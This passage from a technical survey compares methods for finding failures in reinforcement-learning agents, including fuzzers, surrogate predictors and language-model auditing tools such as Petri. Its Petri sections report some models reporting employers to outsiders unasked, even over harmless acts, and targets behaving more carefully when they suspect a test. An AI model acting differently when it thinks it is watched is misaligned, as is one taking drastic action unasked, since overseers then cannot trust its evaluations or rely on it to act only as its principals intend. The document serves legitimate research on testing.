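MDPFuzz fits two statistical models to the states seen so far, one for single states and one for pairs of successive states. An episode counts as new if these models assign it a low probability density. This method, called coverage guidance, requires two density calculations for every step of the episode.

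CureFuzz uses a measure of novelty called curiosity. One neural network learns to predict the output of another, and a large prediction error suggests that the search has rarely encountered the situation. CureFuzz therefore favours test cases with large errors.

### When feedback helps and when it doesn't

Lin and colleagues compared these methods with random testing and their own Prior Random Testing, neither of which uses feedback. The table gives the number of tests before the first failure, averaged over 20 searches per method. CartPole, LunarLander and MountainCar are the pole, spacecraft and hill-climbing tasks from the previous section.

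| Method | Feedback | CartPole | LunarLander | MountainCar | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Random Testing | None | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | None | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | Reward and coverage | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | Reward and curiosity | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| MAP-Elites | Reward and behaviour | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |

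MDPFuzz needed less than a twentieth as many tests as random testing in MountainCar, but nearly five times as many in CartPole. The difference comes mainly from the reward. In MountainCar, the agent loses one point per step and fails if it hasn't climbed the hill after 200 steps, so a car that takes 190 steps earns less than one that takes 110 and is closer to failing. Lin and colleagues mapped the rewards and found that passing tests with low rewards surrounded the failures, so a search that followed falling rewards would reach them.

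In CartPole, every passing episode earns 500 points, so a small mutation to a passing case doesn't change the reward unless it makes the agent fail. MDPFuzz therefore has only its novelty measure to guide it as it mutates cases that have already passed. Since passing cases tend to be close together, mutating them slightly finds failures less effectively than drawing new cases at random.

The reward in LunarLander is misleading because some passing cases in the middle of the search space earn low rewards, while the failures lie towards one corner. MDPFuzz concentrated on the middle but took only 16% more tests than random testing, a difference that could easily be chance over 20 searches. On the humanoid, some failures were next to cases with middling rewards and others were surrounded by high rewards. The guided searches there were sometimes quick and sometimes very slow. The worst case was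 7,992 tests for MAP-Elites, compared with 3,069 for random testing.

Graded feedback may still be possible when the reward is flat. The CartPole agent fails if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart moves too far from the centre, so a tester could record how close each passing episode came to either limit. This would distinguish an episode where the pole stayed nearly upright from one where it reached 11 degrees, even though both earn 500 points.

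The number of tests also leaves out the time spent on guidance. In CartPole, MDPFuzz took 466 seconds to find a failure, about 31 times as long as random testing's 15 seconds, but needed less than 5 times as many tests. On the humanoid, the coverage calculation took about 553 seconds per test case. Preparing the starting pool would have taken more than 12 days, so Lin and colleagues switched the coverage calculation off.

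### The preparatory runs behind the MountainCar result

Lin and colleagues gave MDPFuzz and CureFuzz 2,000 random passing test cases to start from. The reported test counts evidently leave these out, since an average of 96 is too low to include them. The count for MAP-Elites does include its preparation.

Adding the 2,000 runs raises MDPFuzz's MountainCar figure to 2,096, almost the same as the 2,177 for random testing. If each starting case also needed a second run to measure its sensitivity, as in the published procedure, the total would be about 4,100. In CartPole, adding only the 2,000 runs raises the figure to 4,341.

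Simply adding the preparation tests to the fuzzing tests overstates how many tests MDPFuzz needs, because a tester might find a failure while preparing the pool. The MountainCar agent fails on 56 cases in 100,000, so 2,000 random cases have a 67% chance of including at least one failure. A tester who stopped at the first failure would need about 1,230 tests on average, excluding the sensitivity runs, compared with an expected 1,786 for random testing. That reduction of about 31% is useful but far smaller than a factor of 20. In CartPole, the chance of finding a failure during preparation is 99%, so the tester would rarely need to start fuzzing.

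Preparation matters much less in a long search, or when the developers already have thousands of passing runs from training. In Kang and colleagues' 12-hour MountainCar trials, 2,000 extra runs would have added less than half a percent to MDPFuzz's total.

In those trials, random testing found 5,731 crashes, only 2% fewer than MDPFuzz, a difference within the variation between repeated runs. MDPFuzz found 1.4 times as many crashes per test, but random testing made up for this by running 1.4 times as many tests in the same time.

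Several differences could explain why Lin and colleagues found a much larger advantage:

- **The agent.** Kang and colleagues' agent failed about 20 times as often as Lin and colleagues' agent. Random testing needed only about 109 tests per crash, which left much less to save.
- **The test cases.** Kang and colleagues kept the car's starting speed fixed, so the search could not use it to make a case harder.
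- **The measure.** Kang and colleagues counted all the crashes in a fixed time, while Lin and colleagues counted tests up to the first failure and left out the preparation.

Neither experiment varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The difference in failure rates fits the results for splitting, where feedback helped more when failures were rarer.

### Whether coverage guidance is worth its cost

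Pang and colleagues reported that MDPFuzz found more failures with coverage guidance than without it. Mazouni and Gotlieb checked this by comparing MDPFuzz with a simpler fuzzer that kept mutated cases only when they lowered the reward.

The original code had serious bugs. On one task, where several agents must cover a set of landmarks without colliding, it overwrote the starting cases with the states where episodes ended, so the fuzzer was mutating situations where the task was already over. The code also included the simpler fuzzer for only one of the four tasks, and even there it calculated coverage without using it, which slowed the fuzzer down for no benefit. With the bugs fixed, the simpler fuzzer found more failures on three of the four tasks, all except the CARLA driving simulator.

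Mazouni and Gotlieb then rewrote both fuzzers from the published description and compared them on seven tasks. Each fuzzer had 5,000 tests per task, including those used to prepare the pool. The simpler fuzzer found at least as many failures as MDPFuzz on every task, including 175% more on an aircraft collision-avoidance system and 33% more in CARLA. On every task except CARLA, MDPFuzz spent more time calculating coverage than running the agent. Mazouni and Gotlieb also tried 20 combinations of settings for the coverage models, and none made the guidance worthwhile.

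One likely reason is that the novelty measure barely distinguished between episodes, since most density values were either close to zero or extremely large. A new sequence of states is also not necessarily closer to a failure than a familiar one, because an agent can drive safely on many roads it has never seen.

Feedback from the reward alone was much more useful. Both fuzzers beat random testing on six of the seven tasks. On the seventh, LunarLander, all three methods did equally well. Mazouni and Gotlieb found this puzzling, because a map of four million test cases showed that the failures were clustered, which should have helped a fuzzer. The misleading rewards that Lin and colleagues later mapped on the same task are a plausible explanation, although the two teams tested different agents.

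These results are evidence against one way of measuring coverage, not against using novelty to guide tests in general. But if calculating novelty takes as long as running a test, the guidance has to at least double the number of failures found per test to find failures as fast as unguided testing.

### Searching for different kinds of behaviour

Quality-diversity search makes variety an explicit goal. It looks for the worst episode within each kind of behaviour instead of the worst episode overall. Mazouni and colleagues adapted one such method, MAP-Elites, to agent testing in 2024. For LunarLander, it works as follows:

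1. Choose two numbers that describe how the agent behaved, and divide each into ranges to form a grid. Here it is the grid of landing positions and speeds described earlier, which has 2,500 cells.
2. Run 1,000 random test cases and place each in the cell that matches its behaviour. If several land in the same cell, keep only the one with the lowest reward.
3. Select a case from the grid, mutate it and run it.
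4. If the new behaviour belongs in an empty cell, store the case there. If the cell is occupied, replace its case only if the new one earned less.
5. Repeat until the budget runs out, then collect all the cells whose case is a failure.

The search compares each case only with others in its own cell. A hard, fast landing on the left can't displace a gentler landing on the right, so the search keeps several routes to failure open. Multilevel splitting instead applies a single threshold to all cases, which can eliminate all but one of these routes.

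Mazouni and colleagues compared MAP-Elites with Novelty Search, which ignores the reward and looks only for unfamiliar behaviour. Each method had 5,000 tests per task. In the Taxi task, the agent must pick up a passenger and deliver them without hitting a wall. The table shows how many more or fewer failures each method found than random testing.

| Task | MAP-Elites | Novelty Search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
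| LunarLander | up to 206% more | up to 152% more | about the same |
| BipedalWalker | 30% more | 56% more | 17% more |
| Taxi | 12% more | 23% fewer | 27% fewer |

MAP-Elites was the only method that beat random testing on all three tasks. Novelty Search sometimes did better, but its results varied widely between runs and depended heavily on how the testers described behaviour. Across four pairs of measurements used to describe behaviour in BipedalWalker, Novelty Search found from about 20% fewer failures than random testing to 90% more. MAP-Elites found between 11.5% and 30% more than random testing with all four pairs.

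The gain in variety was less consistent. MAP-Elites had a large lead in failure cells on LunarLander, but on BipedalWalker and Taxi neither it nor Novelty Search filled significantly more cells than random testing, so any extra failures were mostly kinds of behaviour already covered.

These were early results on simple tasks. In the newer and much longer trials by Kang and colleagues, a quality-diversity fuzzer covered hardly more behaviour clusters than random testing on BipedalWalker, and fewer in CARLA. The tester's choice of cells or clusters also matters, because a search can only be guided towards variety in the behaviour it measures.

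### More failures or more kinds of failure

Every guided search has to divide its budget between working on cases that look promising and exploring elsewhere. Suppose that random testing finds a failure once in 1,000 tests and a new failure class once in 5,000. Altering a known failure makes the agent fail half the time, but always in the same way. With 10,000 tests, the tester could expect:

| Tests spent altering known failures | Failures found | New classes found |
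|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 60 | 2.0 |
| 5,000 | 2,505 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 0 |

Using 1% of the budget on known failures gives six times as many failures as using none, and hardly affects the search for new classes of failure. Using all of it gives 500 times as many failures but no new classes.

Concentrating on promising cases can cause a method to miss other failures, as the CartPole results of Lin and colleagues show. After finding a failure, their version of MAP-Elites kept mutating it. By a standard measure of spread, its 10,000 tests covered only about 1% of the volume that the same number of random tests covered, while MDPFuzz covered about 60%. MAP-Elites found many failures but missed those where the cart started at the left edge with almost no speed. Lin and colleagues expect that it would be hard to reach them even with many more tests.

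Mazouni and Gotlieb saw a similar pattern in two of their seven tasks, CARLA and the landmark task. When they plotted the failures so that similar ones lay close together, the fuzzers' failures formed tight groups, while those from random testing were scattered. On four other tasks, all three methods found similar ranges of failures, so following the reward doesn't always narrow the search.

How to divide the budget depends on how useful another example of a known failure is. A developer who wants to retrain the agent may need hundreds of examples, but a tester looking for unknown failures needs only enough to confirm that a failure is real and to recognise it when it comes up again. After that, each mutation of the same case uses an episode that could have gone to an untested part of the search space.

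## Predicting failures before running the tests

A surrogate model predicts a test's outcome before the agent runs it, whereas reward, novelty and near misses can guide a search only afterward. The tester can therefore discard unpromising test cases without running them. Developers usually already have the data to train a surrogate, because reinforcement learning runs the agent through thousands of episodes and the training log records which ones failed.

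### What a prediction saves

For the parking agent, the method works like this:

1. During the agent's training, log each layout and whether the agent failed on it.
2. Train a model on the log to predict the chance of failure from the layout.
3. Draw thousands of new layouts and score each one with the model, which takes milliseconds per layout.
4. Run the agent on the layouts with the highest scores, and count only the failures that the simulator confirms.

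A wrong prediction therefore wastes a run but never adds a false failure to the count. The cost per confirmed failure is

(*s* + *c*)/*q* + *T*/*F*

where *c* is the cost of running one test, *s* is the scoring cost per executed test, and *q* is the precision, meaning the share of executed tests that fail. *T* is the cost of training the surrogate, spread over the *F* failures found.

At a failure rate of 1.4%, random testing needs about 71 runs to find each failure. If 20% of the surrogate's top choices fail, guided search needs five. In a short search, training the surrogate can take up much of the time this saves. Suppose a run takes 20 seconds, scoring adds 0.6 seconds per run, and training takes 200 minutes. Random testing then takes about 1,430 seconds per failure, while guided search takes 103 seconds plus a share of the training time. Including training, guided search averages about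 1,300 seconds per failure if the tester stops after ten failures, and 223 seconds after 100.

A surrogate can reduce the number of runs per failure by at most a factor of 1/*r*, where *r* is the failure rate, because its precision can't exceed 100%. The limit is a factor of 71 at a failure rate of 1.4%, but only 3 at 33%. A surrogate can therefore help most when failures are rare, although it then has the fewest examples of failure to learn from.

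### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

The median humanoid agent that Uesato and colleagues tested in 2018 fell once in 110,000 episodes. The finished agent would have fallen only two or three times in as many episodes as its training took, far too few to train a predictor. The researchers therefore used falls by earlier versions of the agent, which fell much more often. They left out the beginning of training, when the agent failed very often. The predictor's inputs were the starting position, how far training had progressed, and how much random noise the agent was adding to its actions.

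A weak version's failures can help predict the finished agent's if the same starting positions are hard for both. In the simplest case, the chance of failure is *g*(*x*) × *h*(*θ*), where *g* depends on the starting position and *h* on the version of the agent. A version that falls 100 times as often then provides 100 times as many examples for learning *g*. An error in *h* changes every score for the finished agent by the same factor, so the ranking of positions stays the same.

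For each run, Uesato and colleagues drew 10,000 random positions and tested the one with the highest score. The median agent fell after 33 runs. It fell after 173 runs when they drew 1,000 positions per run, and after about 11 when they drew 100,000. On a simulated racing track, a guided search found a crash in 5 episodes instead of 1,000. Counting the five minutes spent training the predictor, the guided search was 27 times faster in elapsed time.

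### Using the predictor inside a search

Later methods used the predictor to guide a search as well as to rank random candidates. STARLA, which Zolfagharian and colleagues published in 2022, splices together pieces of different recorded episodes. It joins them at similar states, meaning that the agent rates each possible action about the same in both. A random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, predicts whether each spliced episode contains a failure.

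On separate test data, 97% of the episodes that the forest labelled as failures in the pole-balancing task were failures, as were 99% in the hill-climbing task. In the search, only 44% and 16% of the executed episodes failed, compared with 33% and 13% under random testing. Failures were already so common under random testing that even a perfect predictor could have raised the rate only threefold in pole-balancing and eightfold in hill-climbing. The test data was also easier to classify because it contained complete, real episodes, while the search used spliced ones, some of which the agent would never produce.

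In 2023, Biagiola and Tonella presented INDAGO, which trains a small neural network on the log to predict failures and can start its search from old failures. Its hill climber changes whichever setting most affects the predicted chance of failure, and its genetic search also recombines test cases. The table shows the average number of failures in 100 tests.

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
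|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ranking random candidates | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Hill climbing from old failures | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Genetic search from old failures | 27 | 4 | 42 |

The humanoid results show why testers should measure precision on the finished agent. On log entries held back from training, 62% of the failures INDAGO's network predicted were real, but at most 4% of the tests it helped choose made the finished agent fall. The log mixes data from several versions of the agent, which were also taking random exploratory actions.

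Ranking did no better than random testing on this humanoid, although it had reduced the testing Uesato and colleagues needed by a factor of 3,100. This may be partly because Biagiola and Tonella had less data. Their log for the humanoid held about 7,000 episodes, while Uesato and colleagues trained their predictor on 200,000.

### Searching for likely and varied failures at once

INDAGO's genetic search finds many similar failures. In October 2025, Bartlett and colleagues published INDAGO-Nexus, which gives the search two goals: a high predicted chance of failure and a large distance from the test cases already chosen. The search keeps every candidate that no other beats on both, then picks one that balances the two goals.

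The researchers ran both tools 50 times on each task and clustered the failing trajectories. INDAGO-Nexus found 7 kinds of failure in Parking, against 5 for INDAGO, and a median of 5.5 kinds in the driving task, against 3. On the humanoid, both found one. INDAGO-Nexus's failures were also spread more evenly over the clusters in Parking and driving. On a scale where 100% means equal numbers in every cluster, it scored 62% against INDAGO's 49% in Parking, and 72% against 34% in driving.

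Looking for variety sometimes led to more failures being found. In Parking, INDAGO-Nexus found 10 failures of 7 kinds when it picked candidates by balancing variety with the predicted chance of failure. When Bartlett and colleagues had it pick the candidate with the highest predicted chance of failure instead, it found 7 failures of 4 kinds. In the driving task, the same change produced more failures and about as many kinds.

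Bartlett and colleagues also report that INDAGO-Nexus reached its first failure 18% to 67% sooner, but this result is less convincing. INDAGO's time to a first failure in Parking varied by only about 0.02% between runs, which looks more like the effect of a fixed time limit than of a search that depends partly on chance. The researchers also ran a few of the driving experiments on a different computer that was considerably faster.

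### Imagining the episode before running it

INDAGO's network learns only from the starting layout and the verdict. DREAMTEST, which Xu and colleagues published in October 2026, also learns from the step-by-step record of what happened in between. It is built on a world model, a neural network that predicts how a situation will develop as the agent acts.

1. Train the network on the log to predict, at each step, the next observation, the reward, the agent's next action, whether the episode ends, and whether it ends in failure.
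2. Give it a new test case, such as the shape of a road. From this alone, it computes a starting state.
3. Let it predict the agent's action and the state that follows, and repeat until the episode has probably ended. Neither the simulator nor the agent runs.
4. Produce several of these imagined episodes with random variation, score each one, and average the scores.

The score for one imagined episode is

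Σ (probability that it ends at step *t*) × (predicted chance that an ending at step *t* is a failure).

Suppose a car has a 20% chance of stopping at a sharp bend, where the probability of a crash is 0.9, and an 80% chance of reaching the finish, where that probability is 0.05. The score is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22. Xu and colleagues use the scores only to rank test cases, because they trained on an artificially high share of failures, so the scores are not true probabilities.

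The imagined episodes are far from exact. On roads, the imagined car sometimes keeps driving past the point where the real one crashed. They still help when the outcome depends on a long interaction. When Xu and colleagues scored test cases directly from the same trained network, without imagining an episode, a measure of ranking quality where 1 is perfect fell from 0.39 to 0.18 for roads and from 0.16 to 0.12 for parking. The score hardly changed for the humanoid, probably because its starting posture largely decides whether it will fall.

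### DREAMTEST against other surrogates

Xu and colleagues compared DREAMTEST with five other surrogates on Parking, Humanoid and DonkeyCar, in which a car uses camera images to drive along a track. Each method proposed 50 test cases for the simulator, and they repeated the experiment ten times. They counted only novel failures, those that did not match any in the training log. The table shows the best combination of surrogate and search in each environment, with each surrogate's score averaged over ten trained copies. The last column is calculated from the counts.

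| Environment | DREAMTEST | Best other surrogate | Difference | Runs per novel failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 14.5 | 11.2 | 29% | 3.4 against 4.5 |
| Humanoid | 21.5 | 17.6 | 22% | 2.3 against 2.8 |
| DonkeyCar | 12.2 | 6.8 | 79% | 4.1 against 7.4 |

The humanoid difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.10), but the other two are statistically significant. Random testing and MDPFuzz found fewer than one novel failure in 50 runs in Parking and DonkeyCar, and at most four on the humanoid. Most of the improvement therefore comes from using any good surrogate, and the world model adds less.

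Whether that improvement justifies the extra training depends on how long a run takes. One world model takes about 20 minutes to train for Parking, and INDAGO's network takes less than 10, so ten copies need at least 100 extra minutes of computing. The tester saves about one run per novel failure. These savings make up for the extra training time after about 300 novel failures if a run takes 20 seconds, but after only two if a run takes an hour on a test track with a safety driver.

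Xu and colleagues also clustered the failing trajectories, trying every number of clusters from 2 to 40. When each surrogate ranked 3,000 random candidates, DREAMTEST covered the most for almost every number of clusters in Parking and Humanoid. In DonkeyCar, several other surrogates covered more when there were few clusters, but DREAMTEST led when there were many. Part of that lead comes from DREAMTEST finding more failures, since seven failures can't cover more than seven clusters.

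### Failures that have gone out of date

Results in a training log can become outdated because the agent keeps learning after they are recorded. When Xu and colleagues re-ran logged layouts with the finished parking agent, 71 of the old failures (about 60%) passed and 20 old passes failed, so the failure rate dropped from 2.6% to 1.4%. For the humanoid, 439 failures became passes and 406 passes became failures. Because these two numbers are so close, many of the changes may be due to chance.

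A surrogate trained on outdated failures directs tests towards weaknesses that the agent no longer has. One remedy is to discard the early part of the log. Biagiola and Tonella got the best results by leaving out the first 10% to 50%, depending on the task. Zolfagharian and colleagues sampled later episodes more often, so that the 1,000th was ten times as likely to enter the training data as the 100th. Testers can also re-run the recorded failures, which takes little time for the Parking log because it had only 132. Re-running them won't find tests that used to pass and now fail.

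Re-running old failures can be an effective test on its own. In Biagiola and Tonella's Parking task it produced 31 failures, more than either of INDAGO's searches from old failures, but on the humanoid it produced only one. Uesato and colleagues needed 10,000 episodes to find a fall this way with their median humanoid agent, down from 110,000. But one of their five agents now passed every recorded failure case, so they had to go back to random testing for that agent.

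A search that starts from old failures may just find them again, as DREAMTEST's genetic search mostly did in DonkeyCar. INDAGO's genetic search also starts from old failures, and Biagiola and Tonella did not subtract repeats, so its 42 failures in the driving task may include many. Repeats are useful to a developer checking a repair but waste runs when a tester wants new failures.

Biagiola and Tonella also trained agents for which the old failures were nearly useless as tests. Replaying those failures produced an average of one or two failures per task, and hill climbing from random starting points found three in each task. With a surrogate trained to predict how close an episode came to failing, such as how low the humanoid's body sank, hill climbing found 12 failures for the humanoid and 10 for driving. The surrogate helped because near misses provide training data even when failures are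 scarce. In Parking the count stayed at three. The surrogate there predicted how long the episode would last, and an episode can be long just because the target space is far away.

### Failures missing from the log

Re-running the log can't help find a kind of failure that never occurred during training. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not enough if the finished agent fails in entirely different ways from earlier versions. For the humanoid, they reduced this risk by designing the predictor to give higher scores to positions unlike any in its training data, which made those positions more likely to be tested.

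Xu and colleagues tested a milder version of the problem. They had the surrogates rank layouts whose target space had never been a target in the training data, and measured how often a failing layout ranked above a passing one. Guessing gives 50%. DREAMTEST scored 82% on familiar kinds of layout but only 63% on the new target spaces. INDAGO's network scored 43%, worse than choosing at random. A new target space may not involve a new kind of failure, which could be even harder to predict.

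### A head start or a lower marginal cost

A surrogate can greatly reduce the average number of runs per failure without reducing the number needed to find the next new failure class. Suppose it raises the share of failing tests from 1.4% to 20% by making every class 14 times as likely. If each class is half as common as the one before, the guided search gets about four classes ahead of the unguided one, and then its lead stops growing. After 1,000 runs, either search should be expected to need about 690 more to find its next class.

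With the power-law probabilities used earlier, the guided search would find about six times as many failure classes as random testing in the same number of runs, and it would need about a sixth as many runs to find the next one. The value of a surrogate in a long search therefore depends on how common the rare classes are, which nobody has measured for these agents.

A real surrogate will also favour some classes of failure over others. Suppose a kind of failure occurs in one random test in 1,000 and is missing from the log. If the scores carry no information about it, the guided search will also need about 1,000 runs to find it. If the highest-scoring cases all lie in a part of the search space where it can't happen, the guided search will never find it. The discovery curve would then rise quickly as the search found familiar failures, but flatten sooner than under random testing. Using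 random test cases for half the runs limits how long such a failure goes unfound, as it does with any guess about where failures lie.

The best evidence from a large number of tests comes from Uesato and colleagues' estimates of how often their agents fail, which is a different task from finding a single failure. To get within a factor of three of the true rate, they needed 15,000 guided episodes for the humanoid, compared with 510,000 random ones. That is a 34-fold reduction, far smaller than the 3,100-fold reduction for finding one fall. On the racing track, the reduction was about 200-fold for finding one failure but 14-fold for estimating the rate. They argue that the guided tests must have reached all the kinds of failure, because the estimates would have been unstable if the tests had badly neglected one. That is reasonable for common kinds, but missing a kind that accounts for 5% of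 the falls would lower the estimate by only 5%, which this experiment could not detect.

The other experiments were too short or didn't count classes of failure. Xu and colleagues ran 50 tests per search and Biagiola and Tonella ran 100, which is enough to show that guided search does better early on. Zolfagharian and colleagues ran thousands of episodes but counted individual failures rather than classes of failure. To measure how many additional runs it takes to find each new class, testers would have to continue a guided and a random search for thousands of runs and compare their discovery curves.

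The guided search in such a trial should probably keep learning, since every confirmed result provides a new label from the finished agent. *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments* describes a step in this direction. Its search for environments that provoke varied behaviour maintains a surrogate to reduce the number of simulations. If the surrogate learns from each newly found class of failure, a rare failure could make similar ones easier to find. A surrogate trained only once, on the log of the agent's training, can't improve this way.

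## When language models test language-model agents

A surrogate needs test cases that a computer can compare and a log of thousands of episodes with known outcomes. Testers of language-model agents often have neither. A test case for an office assistant might consist of a page of instructions, a mailbox full of messages and a set of software tools, and somebody has to write all of it. Increasingly, a second language model writes the scenario, plays the people and programs that the agent meets, and judges the result. This makes test cases easy to produce, but finding each new failure can still take a lot of effort because of repeats, mistaken verdicts and very long episodes.

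### Scenarios written in words

Several methods from earlier sections depend on a distance between tests, including those that spread tests apart and those that slightly alter a near miss. Two parking layouts are close together if the cars stand in nearly the same places, but written scenarios such as "the assistant finds signs of fraud in its employer's email" and "a manager asks the assistant to delete records before an inspection" have no such natural distance between them. Changing ten words in a scenario may make no difference, while adding "not" may reverse the situation.

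Testers can use embeddings as a substitute. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if their directions are unrelated. Comparing embeddings works well enough for spotting two descriptions of the same complaint, but two scenarios can read very differently and still expose the same weakness.

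Random testing also loses its simple meaning. A computer can draw parking spaces with equal probability, but nobody can draw evenly from all possible office tasks, so the habits of the model that writes the tests set the distribution. The probability of finding a failure class in one test becomes

*p* = *w* × *f*

where *w* is the chance that the tester writes a suitable scenario and *f* is the chance that the agent then fails. An agent might fail every time in a certain situation. If the tester comes up with that situation once in 10,000 attempts, the failure still takes 10,000 episodes to find on average.

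### An auditing loop

The AI company Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released an open-source testing tool called Petri in October 2025. It works like this:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which describes in ordinary language the situation or behaviour to investigate.
2. An auditor, which is itself a language model, plans the test. It writes the background instructions for the target (the model under test) and invents tools for it to use.
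3. The target acts. The auditor writes the messages that users send and the results that the tools return, so no real mailbox or database is necessary.
4. If the conversation leads nowhere, the auditor can roll it back to an earlier point and try another continuation.
5. A third model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it for qualities such as deception or excessive flattery.
6. Researchers read the transcripts with the most worrying scores and revise the seed instructions.

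Rolling back avoids replaying the beginning, much as multilevel splitting does. But the auditor chooses where to branch case by case instead of following a fixed rule, so the share of branches that end in failure doesn't estimate how often the target would fail in use.

Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Testing one idea took minutes of a researcher's time, since the auditor built the environment and the judge did the first reading of the transcripts. Anthropic considers 111 seed instructions too few to explore many unusual cases.

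Testers can also use the loop to investigate what causes a failure. Some models, acting as assistants in fictional companies, tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. Anthropic removed one feature of the scenario at a time and found that the behaviour depended strongly on how much freedom to act the instructions gave the model. Some models tried to report the company even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. Running variations like these uses episodes without revealing a new failure class, but it helps a tester decide whether two failures belong to the same class.

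Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) enlarged the set to 181 seed instructions. Two auditor models each ran every instruction once, producing 362 transcripts per target. Three judges scored each transcript, for a total of 1,086 scores. Using three judges makes the verdicts more reliable, but the search still covers only 181 ideas. The average scores aren't failure rates, because they depend on how many of the seed instructions could provoke the behaviour, a number Anthropic calls largely arbitrary.

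### When the target recognises the test

Unlike a simulated car, a language model may recognize that its scenario is simulated, and it may then behave more carefully than it would in real use. Suppose a target model fails in 1% of the scenarios it believes are real and never fails when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 40% of scenarios, the observed failure rate drops to 0.6%, and finding a failure takes 167 episodes on average instead of 100.

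Test recognition is a bigger problem when it varies between kinds of scenario. If the agent always recognizes one kind as a test, the failures it should expose will never appear, however many episodes the tester runs. The discovery curve will flatten just as it would if those failures didn't exist.

*Petri 2.0* distinguishes two sources of suspicion. One is carelessness, such as a user who behaves implausibly or a tool that gives contradictory outputs, which testers can fix. The other is the test itself. For example, to find out whether an agent would misuse confidential information, the tester has to give it that information and a chance to misuse it, which may look suspicious.

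Anthropic rewrote its seed instructions to add realistic detail, and had another model check each of the auditor's moves and request a rewrite of any that looked implausible. On Claude models, the rewritten instructions alone led to a median drop of 21.7% in how often targets said they were being tested. The median drop was 37.2% with the checks alone and 47.3% with both. In the example above, a 47.3% drop would lower the rate of suspicion from 40% to 21%, and the number of episodes needed to find a failure from 167 to about 127.

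These figures cover only suspicions that the target put into words. Anthropic expects unspoken suspicion to fall too but has no firm evidence of how much. The greater realism also meant that opportunities for misbehaviour came later and among more routine material, and some targets missed them. When a target misses an opportunity, the episode ends without a failure, but it provides much less evidence of good behaviour than an episode in which the target notices the opportunity and declines it.

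Anthropic has since measured how easily its audit transcripts can be distinguished from real use, and has studied the effect of giving the auditor resources from real deployments. More realistic material may take more work to prepare, so a fair comparison would count that work as well as the episodes it saves.

### A discovery curve from 32 simulated judges

Jung and Na measured how the number of distinct findings grows as more language models test the same chatbot. They created 32 simulated judges, each with an age, occupation, personality and level of expertise. Each judge held a conversation with the chatbot on each of 15 tasks, which covered five areas, such as online shopping and health, and three levels of difficulty. After each reply from the chatbot, the judge wrote a private diary entry with a score and any problems it had noticed.

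The researchers did this with two pairs of models. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the judges and GPT-5.4 was the chatbot. In the second, GLM-5 tested DeepSeek V3.2. Each pair ran 480 sessions, for a total of 960. The first pair's sessions cost $145 and the second's cost $84, for a total of $229.

To count distinct findings, Jung and Na computed an embedding of each observation and merged groups whose average cosine similarity was at least 0.65. For the first pair, the number of findings from *N* judges closely followed

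7.8 × *N*^0.69

This is a power law, like the one Zipf-type frequencies produce. Its slope, 7.8 × 0.69 × *N*^(−0.31), is roughly what one more judge adds. The middle two columns of the table are calculated from the fit, and the last column is Jung and Na's measure of how reliable the panel's scores are.

| Judges | Distinct findings | Findings added by one more judge | Score reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
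| 1 | 7.8 | 5.4 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 20 | 3.5 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 33 | 2.8 | 0.77 |
| 16 | 53 | 2.3 | 0.87 |
| 32 | 85 | 1.8 | 0.93 |

The judging needed for each new finding therefore roughly triples as the panel grows from one judge to 32. This is consistent with Jung and Na's own averages, in which each added judge contributed an average of 4.7 findings as the panel grew from one to four, and 2.0 as it grew from 16 to 32.

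The counts are probably averages per task, not totals for all 15 tasks. Merging removed 75% of the raw observations at 32 judges, so the 85 findings came from about 340 observations. That is about 11 per judge, close to what a single session usually produced. If the counts are averages per task, each additional judge requires one session per task, which costs about 30 cents for the first pair, and the next finding costs about 6 cents at the start and 16 cents at the end.

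Score reliability levels off sooner than the number of findings. It measures the share of variation in a panel's average scores that comes from real differences between tasks rather than between conversations. A panel of eight judges had 82% of the reliability of a panel of 32, but only 42% as many findings. The reliability values match a standard formula for averaging, *k* × 0.29 / (1 + (*k* − 1) × 0.29) for *k* judges, which can never exceed 1, although Jung and Na describe the curve as logarithmic. A tester who stopped once the average score had settled would miss most of the problems that a larger panel could find.

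### What the curve depends on

The exponent of 0.69 depends on the similarity threshold used for merging. Jung and Na tried seven thresholds between 0.50 and 0.80, and the exponent ranged from 0.47 to 0.90. The next finding takes 6.3 times as much effort at 32 judges as at one if the exponent is 0.47, but only 1.4 times as much if it is 0.90. The conversations are the same in both cases, so anyone who quotes the exponent should also quote the threshold.

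When Jung and Na repeated the first experiment with 32 identical judges that had no persona, the exponent was 0.67, so different personas did not cause the shape of the curve. Random variation between conversations was enough to keep turning up new problems at nearly the same declining rate. The order of the judges can't explain the decline either when they are all the same. Order was a concern because Jung and Na added the judges best suited to each task first, which alone could make later judges look less productive.

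Personas did affect how much the judges found in each session. In a smaller experiment on three tasks, judges with detailed personas recorded 47% more observations per session than those with a simple one. Expert personas also covered 114 categories of problem, compared with 60 for novices, because they asked more demanding questions. When Jung and Na used weaker models to score the sessions and list the problems, observations fell from 13.2 to 7.7 per session. The chatbot had not improved, so a low measured failure rate may be partly due to a judge that overlooks failures.

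Most of these findings are complaints about quality, such as one judge's objection that the chatbot had given general troubleshooting steps and ignored an error code in the question. Nobody checked each finding independently. The conversations were short, with at most 20 turns, and tested a chatbot rather than an agent working alone. Nearly every session produced several observations, so 480 sessions were enough for a smooth curve. A severe failure that occurs once in 10,000 episodes would probably not have appeared, and the discovery curve for such failures could have a very different exponent.

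### A tester that repeats its favourite ideas

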